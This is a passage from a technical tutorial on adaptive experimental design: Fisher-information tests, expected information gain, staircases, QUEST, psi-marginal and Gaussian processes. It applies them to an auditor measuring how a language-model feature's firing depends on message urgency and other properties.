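Since the activation is computed anyway, she should save it. For an autoencoder unit, she should save the value from before the ReLU step, where messages that leave the unit silent still give different readings. The extra information depends on the assumed shape of $\mu$, though. A reading at level 9 helps locate a threshold at level 6 only if she knows how activation changes between the two. If the true relation bends where her model has a straight line, readings far from the threshold will give her a precise but wrong estimate of it, and yes-or-no results from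 around level 6 would be safer.

### A test for a finished design

The derivation of the 17.6% and 82.4% levels compared only designs with two levels, placed symmetrically about the threshold. Some design with three levels or unequal shares might be better. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, found a test that covers all designs at once. For each level $u$, it uses the quantity

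$$d(u) = \mathrm{trace}\left(M^{-1} I(u)\right),$$

which compares the information from one more query at $u$ with what the design already collects. The average of $d$ over the design's own queries always equals the number of unknown parameters, here 2, so its maximum is never below 2. According to their theorem, the following three statements are equivalent:

- The design has the largest possible determinant of $M$.
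- No other design has a smaller maximum of $d$.
- The maximum of $d$ equals the number of parameters.

The last of these is easy to check for the design with half of its queries at each of the two levels. There, $d$ is 2 at those levels, 1.72 at the threshold and below 2 everywhere else, so no other design is better. Other curves can need a third level, but *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022) shows that three are always enough for two-parameter models of yes-or-no data.

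Suppose instead that the auditor has put half of her messages at level 4.4 and half at 7.6. Then $d$ reaches its maximum of 3.28 at the threshold, so her next messages should be at that level. The maximum also gives a lower bound on the design's efficiency, which is the share of her queries that the best design would need for the same precision. The bound is the number of parameters divided by the maximum of $d$. Here it is 61%, and the actual efficiency is 82%. She can run this check on the scores the nurse actually gave, which will often differ from the levels she aimed for.

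She has to calculate $d$ from her estimates of $\theta$ and $k$, and the test assumes that the curve has the right shape. A design with as many levels as parameters can't reveal a wrong shape, as Atkinson and Woods point out. With messages only at levels 5 and 7, she would never learn that the feature fails to fire on one emergency in ten, or that it stops firing at level 10. To check for such problems, she can spread one message in ten over the rest of the scale and keep the others at the best levels. The efficiency will still be at least 90%.

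### The best inputs depend on the answer

The auditor can place messages where the feature fires 17.6% and 82.4% of the time only if she knows where those levels are, and she is running the experiment to find out. Atkinson and Woods calculated how efficient the design remains when the threshold is known but the slope is guessed wrong. If the curve is four times as steep as assumed, the efficiency is 5.7%, so the design needs about 17 times as many queries as the best one. If the curve is only a quarter as steep as assumed, the efficiency is 42%. Assuming too shallow a curve is worse because it puts the queries far from the threshold, where a steep curve gives almost certain results. An auditor who is unsure of the slope should therefore keep her first messages fairly close to her best guess of the threshold.

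She can get around the circularity in two main ways. In a sequential design, she starts with a guess, runs a few of the queries that would be best if it were right, updates the guess and repeats. If she has to choose every query in advance, she can pick the design with the highest log determinant, averaged over a prior on the curves she considers plausible. Such designs usually spread the queries over more levels. She could also guard against the worst plausible curve, but Atkinson and Woods warn that this can give a lot of weight to extreme and improbable curves.

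A nurse will probably want to score messages in batches rather than wait for a new one after every result. Paninski conjectured that the best large batch looks like a random sample from the distribution of inputs that maximises the average log determinant. Finding this distribution is much easier than choosing all the messages jointly, because the average has no false peaks where a simple search could get stuck.

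### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a score that needs no initial guess, only a prior. He had in mind experiments whose purpose is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. The expected information gain of an input $x$ is the average fall in entropy that its result $y$ would bring:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(\theta \mid y, x)\right] = H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(y \mid \theta, x)\right].$$

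The second form is usually easier to compute. It is the auditor's total uncertainty about the result minus the part that would remain even if she knew $\theta$. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the same quantity from a forecasting game. The auditor states a probability for every possible threshold, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. The expected information gain is how much she can expect a query to improve that score.

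Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6 or 7, and each result is wrong 10% of the time, as with the unreliable rudeness feature. A message at level 5 splits the candidates evenly, so the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. The errors account for 0.47 bits of that, which leaves 0.53 bits, the same gain as the first test among 16 cut-offs.

A message at level 4 separates one candidate from the other three. The probability of firing is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, the uncertainty about the result is 0.88 bits, and the expected information gain is 0.41 bits. If the feature fires at level 4, her uncertainty falls by 0.79 bits, which is more than any result at level 5 could give her. But the feature fires only 30% of the time, and when it doesn't, her uncertainty falls by 0.25 bits. She would learn nothing from a message at level 8, since all four candidates predict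 the same 90% chance of firing.

A simpler rule, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls maximum entropy sampling, is to pick the input whose result is hardest to predict. In this example, both rules choose level 5 because every result has the same error rate. The rules differ when some inputs are noisier than others. If the feature fires on a random half of garbled messages, whatever their urgency, the simpler rule would keep choosing those messages because their results are as unpredictable as possible. But the results carry no information about the threshold, so the expected information gain is zero.

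Expected information gain and Fisher information are closely related. Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, showed that once the posterior is narrow,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)\, I_\theta(x),$$

in natural units, which are worth 1.44 bits each. For a single unknown, the input with the most Fisher information then also has the highest expected gain. The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. When the auditor knows the threshold of the urgency feature to within a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best possible message is worth about 0.04 bits, less than a tenth of the even split.

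### How good it is to look one step ahead

A greedy auditor always picks the input with the highest expected gain and doesn't plan any further. In general this isn't the best strategy, but Kujala proved that in the long run no other strategy does better. More exactly, as the number of queries grows, the determinant of the posterior covariance close to the true value shrinks as fast as under any other way of choosing inputs. This holds for almost every true value, given the following conditions:

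- The true curve is one of those she considers, and her prior gives some weight to its neighbourhood.
- The unknown numbers lie in a bounded range.
- The probability of each result changes smoothly with them, and no single result is overwhelming evidence.
- For any two possible curves, some input has different firing probabilities under each.
- The results are independent once the curve is given.

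An S-shaped curve with limits on its threshold and slope meets the mathematical conditions. Paninski, who had published a similar theorem earlier, gave two examples of how the greedy rule can fail when the conditions don't hold. In one, the firing probability jumps at two separate thresholds instead of rising smoothly. If results are less noisy around one threshold, the greedy rule keeps refining its estimate of that one and never examines the other. An auditor could have this problem with a feature that has a sharp cut-off in plain prose and another, noisier one in messages from the web form.

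In Paninski's other example, there are infinitely many inputs, each with its own unrelated unknown, and the greedy rule always chooses an untried input over one already tried. In one version, it tests every input exactly once, which is too little to estimate any of the unknowns well. This would happen to an auditor who treated each kind of message as unrelated to the others and never ran out of new kinds. Paninski suggested mixing in random queries at a decreasing rate, which would fix many such cases without making the method less efficient in the long run.

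Kujala also worked out how much adaptive choice can reduce the number of queries. In his example, a threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and the curve has $k = 1$. The greedy rule soon places nearly all its queries close to the threshold, where each has a Fisher information of 1/4. A design that spreads its queries evenly from 0 to 100 averages less than 1/100 per query, so it needs at least 25 times as many queries for the same accuracy.

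The same calculation works for any range. Let $W$ be the width of the range in units of $1/k$. On this scale, $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the response curve, so the area under it equals the total rise of the curve, which can't exceed 1. The average information over the range is therefore at most $1/W$, compared with $1/4$ at the threshold, and

$$\frac{\text{queries with even spreading}}{\text{queries at the threshold}} \approx \frac{1/4}{1/W} = \frac{W}{4}.$$

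For the urgency feature, a scale of 10 points and a $k$ of 1.5 give a $W$ of 15, so the auditor saves a factor of just under 4. If she already knows that the threshold lies between 4 and 8, the factor is only about 1.7. It also shrinks if she needs to estimate the slope, because spread-out messages are fairly good for that. By the determinant criterion, the factor is then about $W/8$, or a little under 2 for the whole urgency scale. Kujala's 25-fold saving therefore depends on a curve that is very steep relative to the search range. Adaptive choice is most valuable for a feature that switches on sharply at an unknown point on a long scale, and much less valuable for one that fades in gradually.

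Queries also differ in how much time or other resources they use. Kujala divides the expected gain of each input by its expected resource use and picks the input with the highest ratio. He proved that this rule is optimal in the same long-run sense, with total resource use in place of the number of queries. In his example, a trial takes four times as long if the observer fails to detect the stimulus. The best stimulus is then one that the observer detects two-thirds of the time rather than half, and the rule saves 10% of the total time.

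The saving can be larger when some inputs take much longer to prepare. Suppose the nurse can score an existing message in one minute, but writing and checking a new one takes five. A new message at the threshold gives 2.8 times as much information about the threshold as an existing message on which the feature had a 10% chance of firing. The existing message still gives more information per minute, because it takes a fifth of the time.

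### Short runs and wrong models

Kujala's theorem applies in the limit of many queries, but an audit may have only 60. Early on, the posterior can have several peaks, each a different explanation of the results so far. In the long run, the greedy rule uses nearly all its queries to refine the leading explanation, and the number it uses to rule out the others grows only logarithmically. An auditor with few queries may care more about not settling on the wrong explanation than about estimating the threshold to two decimal places.

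Looking one step ahead can also miss queries that are useful only in pairs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a feature responds the same way to a case written in plain prose and in a web form, and in each format the feature is equally likely to fire or not, independently of the other. Either query alone has an expected gain of zero for this question, because one result leaves the probability of a match at one half, but the two results together answer it. A greedy rule that scored queries only by this question would therefore give no reason to run either. Scoring the pair as a single query solves the problem.

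A wrong model is a more serious threat. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) derived three such scores, each for a different thing an experimenter might want to learn. He warned that all three assume the true hypothesis is among those being considered, which he thought might be "their main weakness". Suppose the urgency feature misses 5% of clear emergencies for reasons unrelated to urgency, but the auditor's curve has no lapse rate. Early in the run, she tries a message at level 10, and the feature doesn't fire. With a $k$ of 1.5, her model gives this result a probability of 0.25% if the threshold is 6 and 4.7% if it is 8. This one chance miss therefore multiplies the odds of 8 against 6 by 19. If her model had included a 5% lapse rate, the factor would have been 1.8.

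The greedy rule makes this worse because it chooses the next messages using the same wrong model. It would now favour messages around level 8, where the feature fires most of the time and each result gives little information about a threshold of 6. A random sample would still cover the rest of the scale.

The auditor can look for this problem by comparing the gain she expected from each query with the fall in entropy she actually got. The two will differ by chance, but *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) found that errors in the model widen the gap, and it treats the gain calculated after the data are in as the better guide. If her results are persistently less informative than expected, she should suspect that the curve is wrong. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead proposes an updating rule that is less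 sensitive to errors in the model, both for choosing queries and for analysing their results.

In experiments, the benefit of choosing inputs carefully varies. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System* (Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) compared 14 rules for choosing inputs with uniformly random selection, using a detailed simulation of heating and cooling in buildings. The models had to learn a complicated system rather than fit a simple curve. The rules generally beat random selection and cut prediction error by up to 54%, but the size and consistency of the improvement depended on the rule and the test conditions.

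## Measuring a response curve along one graded property

Since the nineteenth century, psychologists in the field of psychophysics have estimated response curves from people's yes-or-no answers. A typical experiment varies the brightness of a light or the size of a disk and records how often a person notices the difference. People have little patience for repeated trials, so psychologists developed methods that choose each stimulus based on the answers so far. An auditor can use the same methods to measure how a feature's firing depends on one graded property, such as urgency.

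### The psychometric function

Psychologists call the response curve a psychometric function. The form in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* is a common one and has four parameters. For the urgency feature, it becomes

$$p(u) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(u-\theta)}}.$$

The threshold $\theta$ and the slope $k$ have the same roles as before. The guess rate $\gamma$ is the probability that the feature fires on a message with no urgency, and the lapse rate $\lambda$ is the probability that it does not fire on a clear emergency. The curve rises from $\gamma$ to $1-\lambda$ instead of from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ marks the middle of that rise. With a guess rate of 2%, a lapse rate of 10% and a $k$ of 1, the feature fires half the time on messages 0.18 points above $\theta$.

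The name "guess rate" comes from experiments in which a person chooses between two stimuli. Someone who perceives nothing is still right half the time, so the experimenter knows $\gamma$ in advance. For a feature, $\gamma$ is a false-alarm rate, which the auditor has to estimate and which can depend heavily on message length. The feature gives one number per token, and the natural rule is that it fires on a message if its value on any token exceeds the firing level. If it wrongly fires on one irrelevant token in 1,000, independently of the others, it will fire on 5% of trivial messages with 50 tokens and 26% of those with 300.

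People lapse when their attention wanders, and a feature lapses when something other than low urgency keeps it silent, for example when a more specific feature fires in its place. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors that remain however strong the stimulus is, so some misses near the top of the scale aren't lapses. If $\theta$ is 6 and $k$ is 1, a feature with no lapses still misses 12% of messages at level 8 and just under 2% at level 10. *Psychophysical measurements in children* instead defines the lapse rate as the share of trials on which the child wasn't attending. Half of the guesses on those trials are right, so a lapse rate of 5% lowers the top of the curve only to 97.5%.

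### Setting up the measurement

The auditor should check the scale first. She can ask two nurses to score the same 50 texts for urgency without seeing the activations or each other's scores. If they often disagree about which of two texts is more urgent, no method of choosing queries will give her a meaningful threshold.

If the property is a quantity, such as a dose or a waiting time, she also has to decide how to space the levels. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the internal representations of numbers, durations and distances in a Llama and a Mistral model. The gaps between representations matched differences in the logarithm of the quantity much more closely than differences in the quantity itself. Equal ratios, such as waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, are therefore a better default than equal differences.

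Next, she needs several different messages at every level, as many as she may want to run there, because repeating a message adds no information. Most queries will end up near the threshold, which she doesn't know yet, so she needs plenty of messages across the whole middle of the scale. The messages should differ in the medical complaint, the writer and the format, and she should pick among them at random each time.

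She also has to fix the firing level before the first query, because adjusting it after seeing results would let her move the threshold almost anywhere. For a neuron or a direction, she could set the firing level at the activation that only 1% of clinicians' routine notes exceed.

Finally, she chooses a family of curves and a prior. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, write that choosing a cumulative normal curve over a logistic one, which is used here, makes practically no difference, but they recommend including a lapse term. A flat prior over the plausible thresholds and slopes is a reasonable start, but its limits can be too narrow. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022), in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, had to exclude three of the 26 people in their first experiment because the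 estimated spread of the curve reached the highest value allowed. If the auditor's posterior piles up at an edge, she should widen the range and recalculate.

### Staircases and QUEST

The simplest adaptive method is the staircase. The auditor starts in the middle of the scale, then moves down a step whenever the feature fires and up a step whenever it doesn't. The levels soon hover around the point where the feature fires half the time. She stops after a set number of reversals (changes of direction) and averages the levels of the last few. Paire and colleagues ran three staircases at once from different starting points and averaged the last five reversals of each.

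Unequal steps lead to other points on the curve. If she moves down by half a point after each firing and up by one and a half after each silence, she will settle around the level where the feature fires 75% of the time, because $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.25 \times 1.5$. A hospital that cares more about missed emergencies than about false alarms might prefer to know that level.

A staircase is a good choice when the experimenter wants only one point on the curve and would rather not assume the curve's shape. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018), in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, simulated six procedures with 60 trials each, on 240 types of observer. They scored each procedure from 0 to 1 by how often its estimates fell within various distances of the true value. For the threshold, two methods that adjust their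 step size as they go scored about 0.88, the same as psi, a Bayesian method that takes far more computing. The method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter fixes all the levels in advance, scored 0.72. For the slope, psi scored highest, at 0.85. The simulated observers never lapsed, which probably makes the simpler methods look better than they are, since one lapse can send a staircase several steps in the wrong direction.

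QUEST replaces the fixed steps with Bayesian updating. The auditor treats the slope, guess rate and lapse rate as known, and keeps a probability for each possible threshold. As *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes it, she presents each new stimulus at the current estimate of the threshold. A variant called ZEST uses the posterior mean as that estimate. *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method*, for example, fixed the slope at 3.5 and the lapse rate at 1%, and estimated only the faintest smell that a person could reliably pick out.

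Suppose the urgency threshold is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8, $k$ is 1, and there are no false alarms or lapses. The mean threshold is 5, so the auditor runs a message of urgency 5, and the feature fires. After she updates the probabilities, the mean is 3.4, so she runs a message of urgency 3, and the feature doesn't fire.

| Threshold | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
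| Chance of firing at level 5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| After it fires at level 5 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Chance of silence at level 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| After silence at level 3 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The mean is now 4.2, and her next message will have an urgency of 4. The second result raised her uncertainty from 1.56 to 1.68 bits of entropy. This can happen because a query reduces uncertainty only on average. If the feature had fired at level 3, the entropy would have dropped to 0.86 bits.

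QUEST is the right choice when she already has a good estimate of the slope, for instance from an earlier run on clinicians' notes. If the slope is wrong, she will still move towards the threshold, but the probabilities will misstate how close she is.

### Psi, QUEST+ and psi-marginal

The psi method estimates the threshold and the slope together. Kontsevich and Tyler introduced it in 1999, and Barthelmé and Mamassian write it out step by step. The auditor lists possible pairs of threshold and slope, gives each a probability, and then repeats the following:

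1. For each level she could test, she averages the chance of firing over all the pairs, weighted by their probabilities.
2. She works out what the posterior would be if the feature fired and what it would be if it didn't, and calculates the entropy of each.
3. She averages the two entropies, weighted by the chance of each result.
4. She tests the level with the lowest average and updates the probabilities.

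Psi applies the one-step rule of highest expected information gain to a response curve. In the example, after the feature fired at level 5, a message at level 4 has an expected gain of 0.27 bits and one at level 3 has 0.25, so Psi would choose level 4, whereas QUEST chose level 3. The difference is small because the example has only one unknown. Psi is worth the extra computation when the slope matters too, for instance if the hospital wants to know how consistently the alarm treats borderline messages. Estimating the slope may take many more queries than estimating the threshold. Paire and colleagues cite one set of simulations in which 64 trials were enough to estimate the slope accurately, and another that needed at least 200.

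*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) extended the approach to any number of parameters, graded properties and possible outcomes. The auditor can now estimate the guess and lapse rates along with the other parameters. She can also record each result as silent, weak or strong instead of yes or no, which keeps some of the information that a single cut-off discards. But the grid grows quickly as parameters are added. With 20 values per parameter, four parameters give 160,000 combinations and six give 64 million. *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* reports that the method does not scale well beyond four dimensions.

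Psi and QUEST+ also have the less obvious problem of weighting a bit of information about the slope the same as a bit about the threshold. Suppose the auditor has narrowed the threshold to 5.9 or 6.1 but doesn't know whether the slope $k$ is 0.5 or 3. A message at level 8 then has an expected gain of 0.14 bits, compared with 0.008 at level 6, so psi selects level 8. But nearly all of that gain is about the slope, and level 6 is about 30 times more informative about the threshold.

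Psi-marginal fixes this. Before calculating each entropy, the auditor adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that share a threshold, so that only uncertainty about the threshold counts. The slope can still vary, but she uses queries to learn about it only when that helps her estimate the threshold. Psi-marginal is therefore the natural choice when she wants to estimate one or two parameters without assuming values for the others. She can also use it to estimate the lapse rate.

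Methods that target the threshold rarely test clear emergencies, so they provide little information about lapses. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes catch trials, a fixed share of trials at a level so high that anyone paying attention should answer correctly. Their results aren't used to choose the next level. The auditor can do the same with messages of urgency 10, but she needs a fair number of them. If the feature fires on all of 20 clear emergencies, its lapse rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If it fires on all of 60, the upper limit falls to about 5%.

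When the queries are done, she should fit the curve once more with the lapse rate free to vary. According to *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*, this reduces the bias from isolated lapses. She should then report the range of thresholds that contains 95% of the posterior probability, along with the kinds of message she tested. After the two queries in the table, she could say only that the threshold is probably between 2 and 6. She should not report the share of her messages on which the feature fired, because she chose most of them for being near the threshold.

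### Features that peak and fall

All of these methods, in their usual form, assume that firing never decreases as urgency rises. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this kind of assumption is false. They simulated people judging which of two images looks closer. Most people get better at this as the difference between the two eyes' views grows, but when it is too large, some lose the impression of depth and get worse. They compared constant stimuli with five Bayesian methods, using 60, 90 or 120 trials and 2,000 repetitions for each of 13 thresholds.

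When performance only rose, the Bayesian methods did far better than constant stimuli. Their median bias was below 1% of the true threshold, compared with more than 3.5% for constant stimuli. With 120 trials, psi-marginal's estimates varied 3.6 times less than those from constant stimuli and 1.6 times less than those from psi. With 60 trials, psi-marginal was about as good as psi with 120. The comparison with constant stimuli somewhat favors the Bayesian methods, because the fixed levels ran from 1 to 3,000 units, a much wider range than usual. As with Kujala's calculation, the gain would be smaller on a scale of 0 to 10.

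When performance rose and then fell, every method that assumed a steady rise failed. The median bias was above 4,000%, so the median estimate was more than 41 times the true threshold. Doubling the trials from 60 to 120 hardly helped.

The same thing can happen in the urgency example. Suppose the true threshold is 4, but the feature doesn't fire on the most extreme emergencies. After the two queries in the table, the auditor gives a threshold of 8 a probability of 4%. She then runs two messages of urgency 10, and the feature fires on neither. If the curve can only rise, a high threshold is the best explanation, so the probability of 8 rises to 89%. She would conclude that the feature responds only to the most urgent messages, when it actually responds from urgency 4 upward until the emergencies become extreme.

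Chopin and colleagues solved the problem by letting the curve come down again. For a feature, their idea becomes

$$p(u) = \max\{\gamma,\; c(u)\,p_{\text{rise}}(u)\}, \qquad c(u) = \min\{1,\; 1 - s\,(u-d)\},$$

where $p_{\text{rise}}$ is the four-parameter curve, $d$ is the level at which the fall begins and $s$ is its steepness. With $d = 7$ and $s = 0.25$, firing drops to half of what it would have been at level 9 and to a quarter at level 10. If $s$ is zero, the curve only rises. The team tied $d$ to the rising part of the curve, so they had only one more number to estimate.

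With this change, the median bias fell below 5% for every method. Psi-marginal and a variant that narrows its grid during the run did best, and with 120 trials they were about as precise as on curves that only rise. When the curve only rose, allowing for a fall did not worsen these two methods' estimates at 120 trials.

The disadvantage at 60 trials also appeared in a test with simulated people who answered completely at random. A method missed such a person if it reported a measurable threshold. When the methods assumed a steady rise, they missed at most about 1% of random responders. Allowing for a fall makes the curve more flexible, and so easier to fit to noise. With that allowance, psi-marginal missed about 4% with 60 trials, 1% with 90 and 0.15% with 120. Psi missed more than a fifth even with 120 trials, and constant stimuli missed more than half.

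A feature that has nothing to do with urgency is the counterpart of a random responder. An auditor who runs one of these methods on it will still get a threshold. Before reporting that threshold, she should check that the fitted curve predicts the results clearly better than a flat line.

Some features peak and then fall, as the number neurons with bell-shaped curves do, so the auditor should allow for a fall unless she has good evidence against one. Starting with a coarse sweep also helps. Chopin and colleagues began every adaptive run with 12 fixed trials, from very strong to very weak, and she could begin with two messages at each of the 11 levels of urgency. After that, psi-marginal is a good default because she knows the limits of the scale. The researchers recommend the variant with the narrowing grid when the range is uncertain. If the target is the peak, as it might be for a number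 neuron, they point to a staircase designed to find it.

Their results probably show these methods at their best, because the curve used to analyse the answers had the same form as the one that generated them and could fall in only one way. A feature that fires at levels 3 and 8 but not in between would not fit this model either.

### Trained query policies

Psi and its relatives recalculate the expected gain of every candidate level after every result. A newer approach is to train a neural network to choose the queries. In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated experiments, each with a true curve drawn from the prior. The network picks a query, receives a simulated answer and outputs updated probabilities for the curve's parameters. It is rewarded for increasing the log probability it assigns to their true values. After training, it can pick each query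 in a single forward pass.

On the four-parameter psychometric function, with 30 queries per run, ALINE, QUEST+ and psi-marginal estimated the threshold and slope about equally well. ALINE and psi-marginal were much more accurate than QUEST+ on the guess and lapse rates, because QUEST+ kept choosing queries that were mainly informative about the threshold and slope. ALINE learned, without being given a placement rule, to test near the threshold when estimating the threshold and slope, and at the extremes of the scale when estimating the guess and lapse rates. These placements match the ones the formulas give.

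ALINE's advantage is speed. It took 0.002 seconds to choose a query, compared with 0.02 for psi-marginal and 0.07 for QUEST+. These differences don't matter if a nurse needs a minute to score each message. They could matter to someone who already has scored messages and measures 10,000 features with 60 queries each. Choosing the queries would take about 20 minutes with ALINE, 3.3 hours with psi-marginal and nearly 12 hours with QUEST+. But training a model for 100,000 rounds took Huang and colleagues about 20 hours, and a different prior requires new training.

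*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed part of that limitation in November. Its network, IMBUE, accepts a prior or the results of earlier experiments as extra input, without retraining. A filter compares each piece of outside information with the current experiment's results so far and drops whatever seems inconsistent. In training, 30% of the earlier experiments were irrelevant, so that the network would learn not to rely on them automatically.

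On the psychometric task, IMBUE received data from five previous participants. When they resembled the new participant, IMBUE's error for the threshold and slope was lower than that of ALINE, QUEST+ and psi-marginal from the second query onwards, though the gap narrowed towards the 30th. When the previous participants were irrelevant, IMBUE did about as well as the other methods. ALINE did not improve when given the same data without any preparation, even when the previous participants were relevant.

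The comparison doesn't show that a trained policy is necessary, because QUEST+ and psi-marginal received no earlier data. An auditor could give them some of the same benefit by basing their priors on earlier curves. The "relevant" participants were also small variations on the new participant. Response curves may not be that similar across features, and neither team tested its method on features. For a single feature and a few dozen rated messages, psi-marginal is simpler and probably just as good.

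### Response curves measured in language and vision-language models

Researchers have already used psychophysics on models, though mostly on their answers rather than their features. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed images of filtered noise to eight open models and asked whether they could see a pattern. For each spatial frequency (how fine the pattern is), they used a fixed set of 160 contrast levels, with ten images at each level. They asked the question in 25 wordings, fitted a curve for each frequency and wording, and defined the threshold as the contrast at which the model said yes half the time.

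No model matched human vision in both the shape and the overall level of its sensitivity. The estimates also depended strongly on the wording of the question. Some models, such as the InternVL 2.5 family, often changed their answer about the same image when the researchers rephrased the question, while LLaVA 1.5 was more stable. A threshold measured with a single wording could therefore be very precise and still be a poor measure of the model's visual sensitivity.

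A fixed set of levels was a reasonable choice here, because a computer can set the contrast of an image exactly and nobody has to rate it. But it took many queries, 1,600 for each curve and 40,000 for each model and frequency. If 100 adaptive queries per curve had been enough, the 40,000 would have fallen to 2,500. The fitted curve also had no guess or lapse rate, so a model that tends to output "yes" for blank images would appear more sensitive than it is.

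Cacioli asked language models which of two quantities was larger, in forms such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". He used 1,500 pairs with six fixed ratios, from 1.05 to 3, and estimated each model's Weber fraction, the relative difference it needs to tell two quantities apart. The estimates were 0.20 for the Llama model, 0.18 for a Qwen model and 0.53 for the Mistral model. The first two estimates are in the human range, but their 95% intervals run from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

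The intervals are this wide despite 1,500 pairs partly because too few of the pairs were hard. Llama was right 75% of the time at the smallest ratio and 89% at the largest, so the experiment covered little of the rise in accuracy from chance. Cacioli attributes Qwen's wide interval to its high accuracy at most of the levels tested. An adaptive method would have moved to harder pairs.

In the same study, the Llama and Mistral models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, even though their internal representations of these were as orderly as those of numbers. Cacioli suggests that mixed units, such as minutes and hours, may have made the comparisons harder. Whatever the cause, a response curve for a model's answers can't replace a response curve for one of its features, or vice versa.

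### How features differ from human observers

Experiments on a network avoid some of the difficulties of experiments on people, who get tired and bored and improve with practice. Paire and colleagues kept their sessions to about an hour and began each with 64 practice trials that they didn't analyse. A network's weights stay the same between queries, and if the auditor submits each message separately, earlier messages can't affect the result. The auditor needs no practice trials and can stop for a week in the middle of a run. But the nurse who scores the messages does get tired, and her standards may drift, so the auditor should give her the messages in random order and include some of them twice.

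A worse problem is that messages that follow the same template tend to share their errors. Averaging over many of them therefore removes less error than averaging a person's repeated answers to the same stimulus.

A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much this matters. If the $n$ messages come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$ after allowing for urgency, they are worth about

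$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent messages. With 60 messages from six templates and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 21. Psi-marginal would treat them as 60 and report an interval that is too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. If the auditor instead writes 30 templates and uses each twice, the same 60 messages are worth 50. She can also leave out one template at a time and recalculate the threshold. If it moves by a full point when she drops the web-form messages, she should measure a separate curve for the web form.

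## Mapping responses when inputs vary in several ways

A response curve for urgency averages over everything else about a message. But the urgency feature may also respond to the message's length, how much clinical vocabulary it contains and how late the main symptom appears, and the auditor may want to know how these properties jointly affect the feature's firing. Dividing each of the four properties into 10 levels and testing every combination would require 10,000 cells, and adding a fifth property would require 100,000. At a minute per message, the nurse would need about 167 hours to score one message for each of the 10,000 cells, and a single result per cell would provide little information about the firing probability there.

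Marticorena, Wissmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multidimensional Bayesian Active Machine Learning of Working Memory Task Performance* that most cognitive experiments still vary only one factor and summarise performance as a single number. In their own memory task, they varied two factors together and chose the trials adaptively.

### Assumptions that replace the grid

The grid takes so many queries because it treats every cell as unrelated to its neighbours. The auditor can use fewer queries only if she makes an assumption that lets her predict the results in some cells from the results in others.

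She might assume that the properties are additive, so that each shifts the log odds of firing by its own amount, whatever the others are:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = b + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + g_3(x_3) + g_4(x_4).$$

With 10 levels per property, this leaves 37 unknown numbers instead of 10,000, or five if each $g$ is a straight line. Letting every pair of properties interact raises the total from 37 to 523.

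Additivity can fail badly, for example if the feature fires on urgent messages only when they also contain clinical vocabulary. Suppose the auditor starts from a routine clinical note and changes one property at a time. When she makes the note urgent, the feature fires. When she rewrites the routine note in plain words, the feature still doesn't fire, so she concludes that vocabulary doesn't matter. Testing an urgent message in plain words would have shown her that it does. Before relying on additivity, she should therefore test a few messages for each of the 16 combinations of high and low levels of the four properties.

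She could also assume smoothness, meaning that messages with similar properties get similar activations. Or she might assume that only a few of the properties matter. If the feature depends on just two of the four, 100 cells are enough, although she has to find out which two. A few irrelevant candidate properties needn't add many queries, as in the overlap theorem of Aaronson and colleagues.

### Gaussian process models of a response surface

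A Gaussian process is a prior on whole response surfaces, and it can express all three assumptions. Let $f(x)$ be the average activation of messages with properties $x$, measured from the firing level. Before any query, the values of $f$ at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel gives their covariance. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\sum_j \frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{2\ell_j^2}\right).$$

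The length scale $\ell_j$ sets how far apart two messages can be on property $j$ before the result for one stops helping to predict the result for the other. If the fitted length scale for a property is very long, that property has little effect on the response. To build in additivity, the auditor can replace the kernel with a sum of kernels, one for each property.

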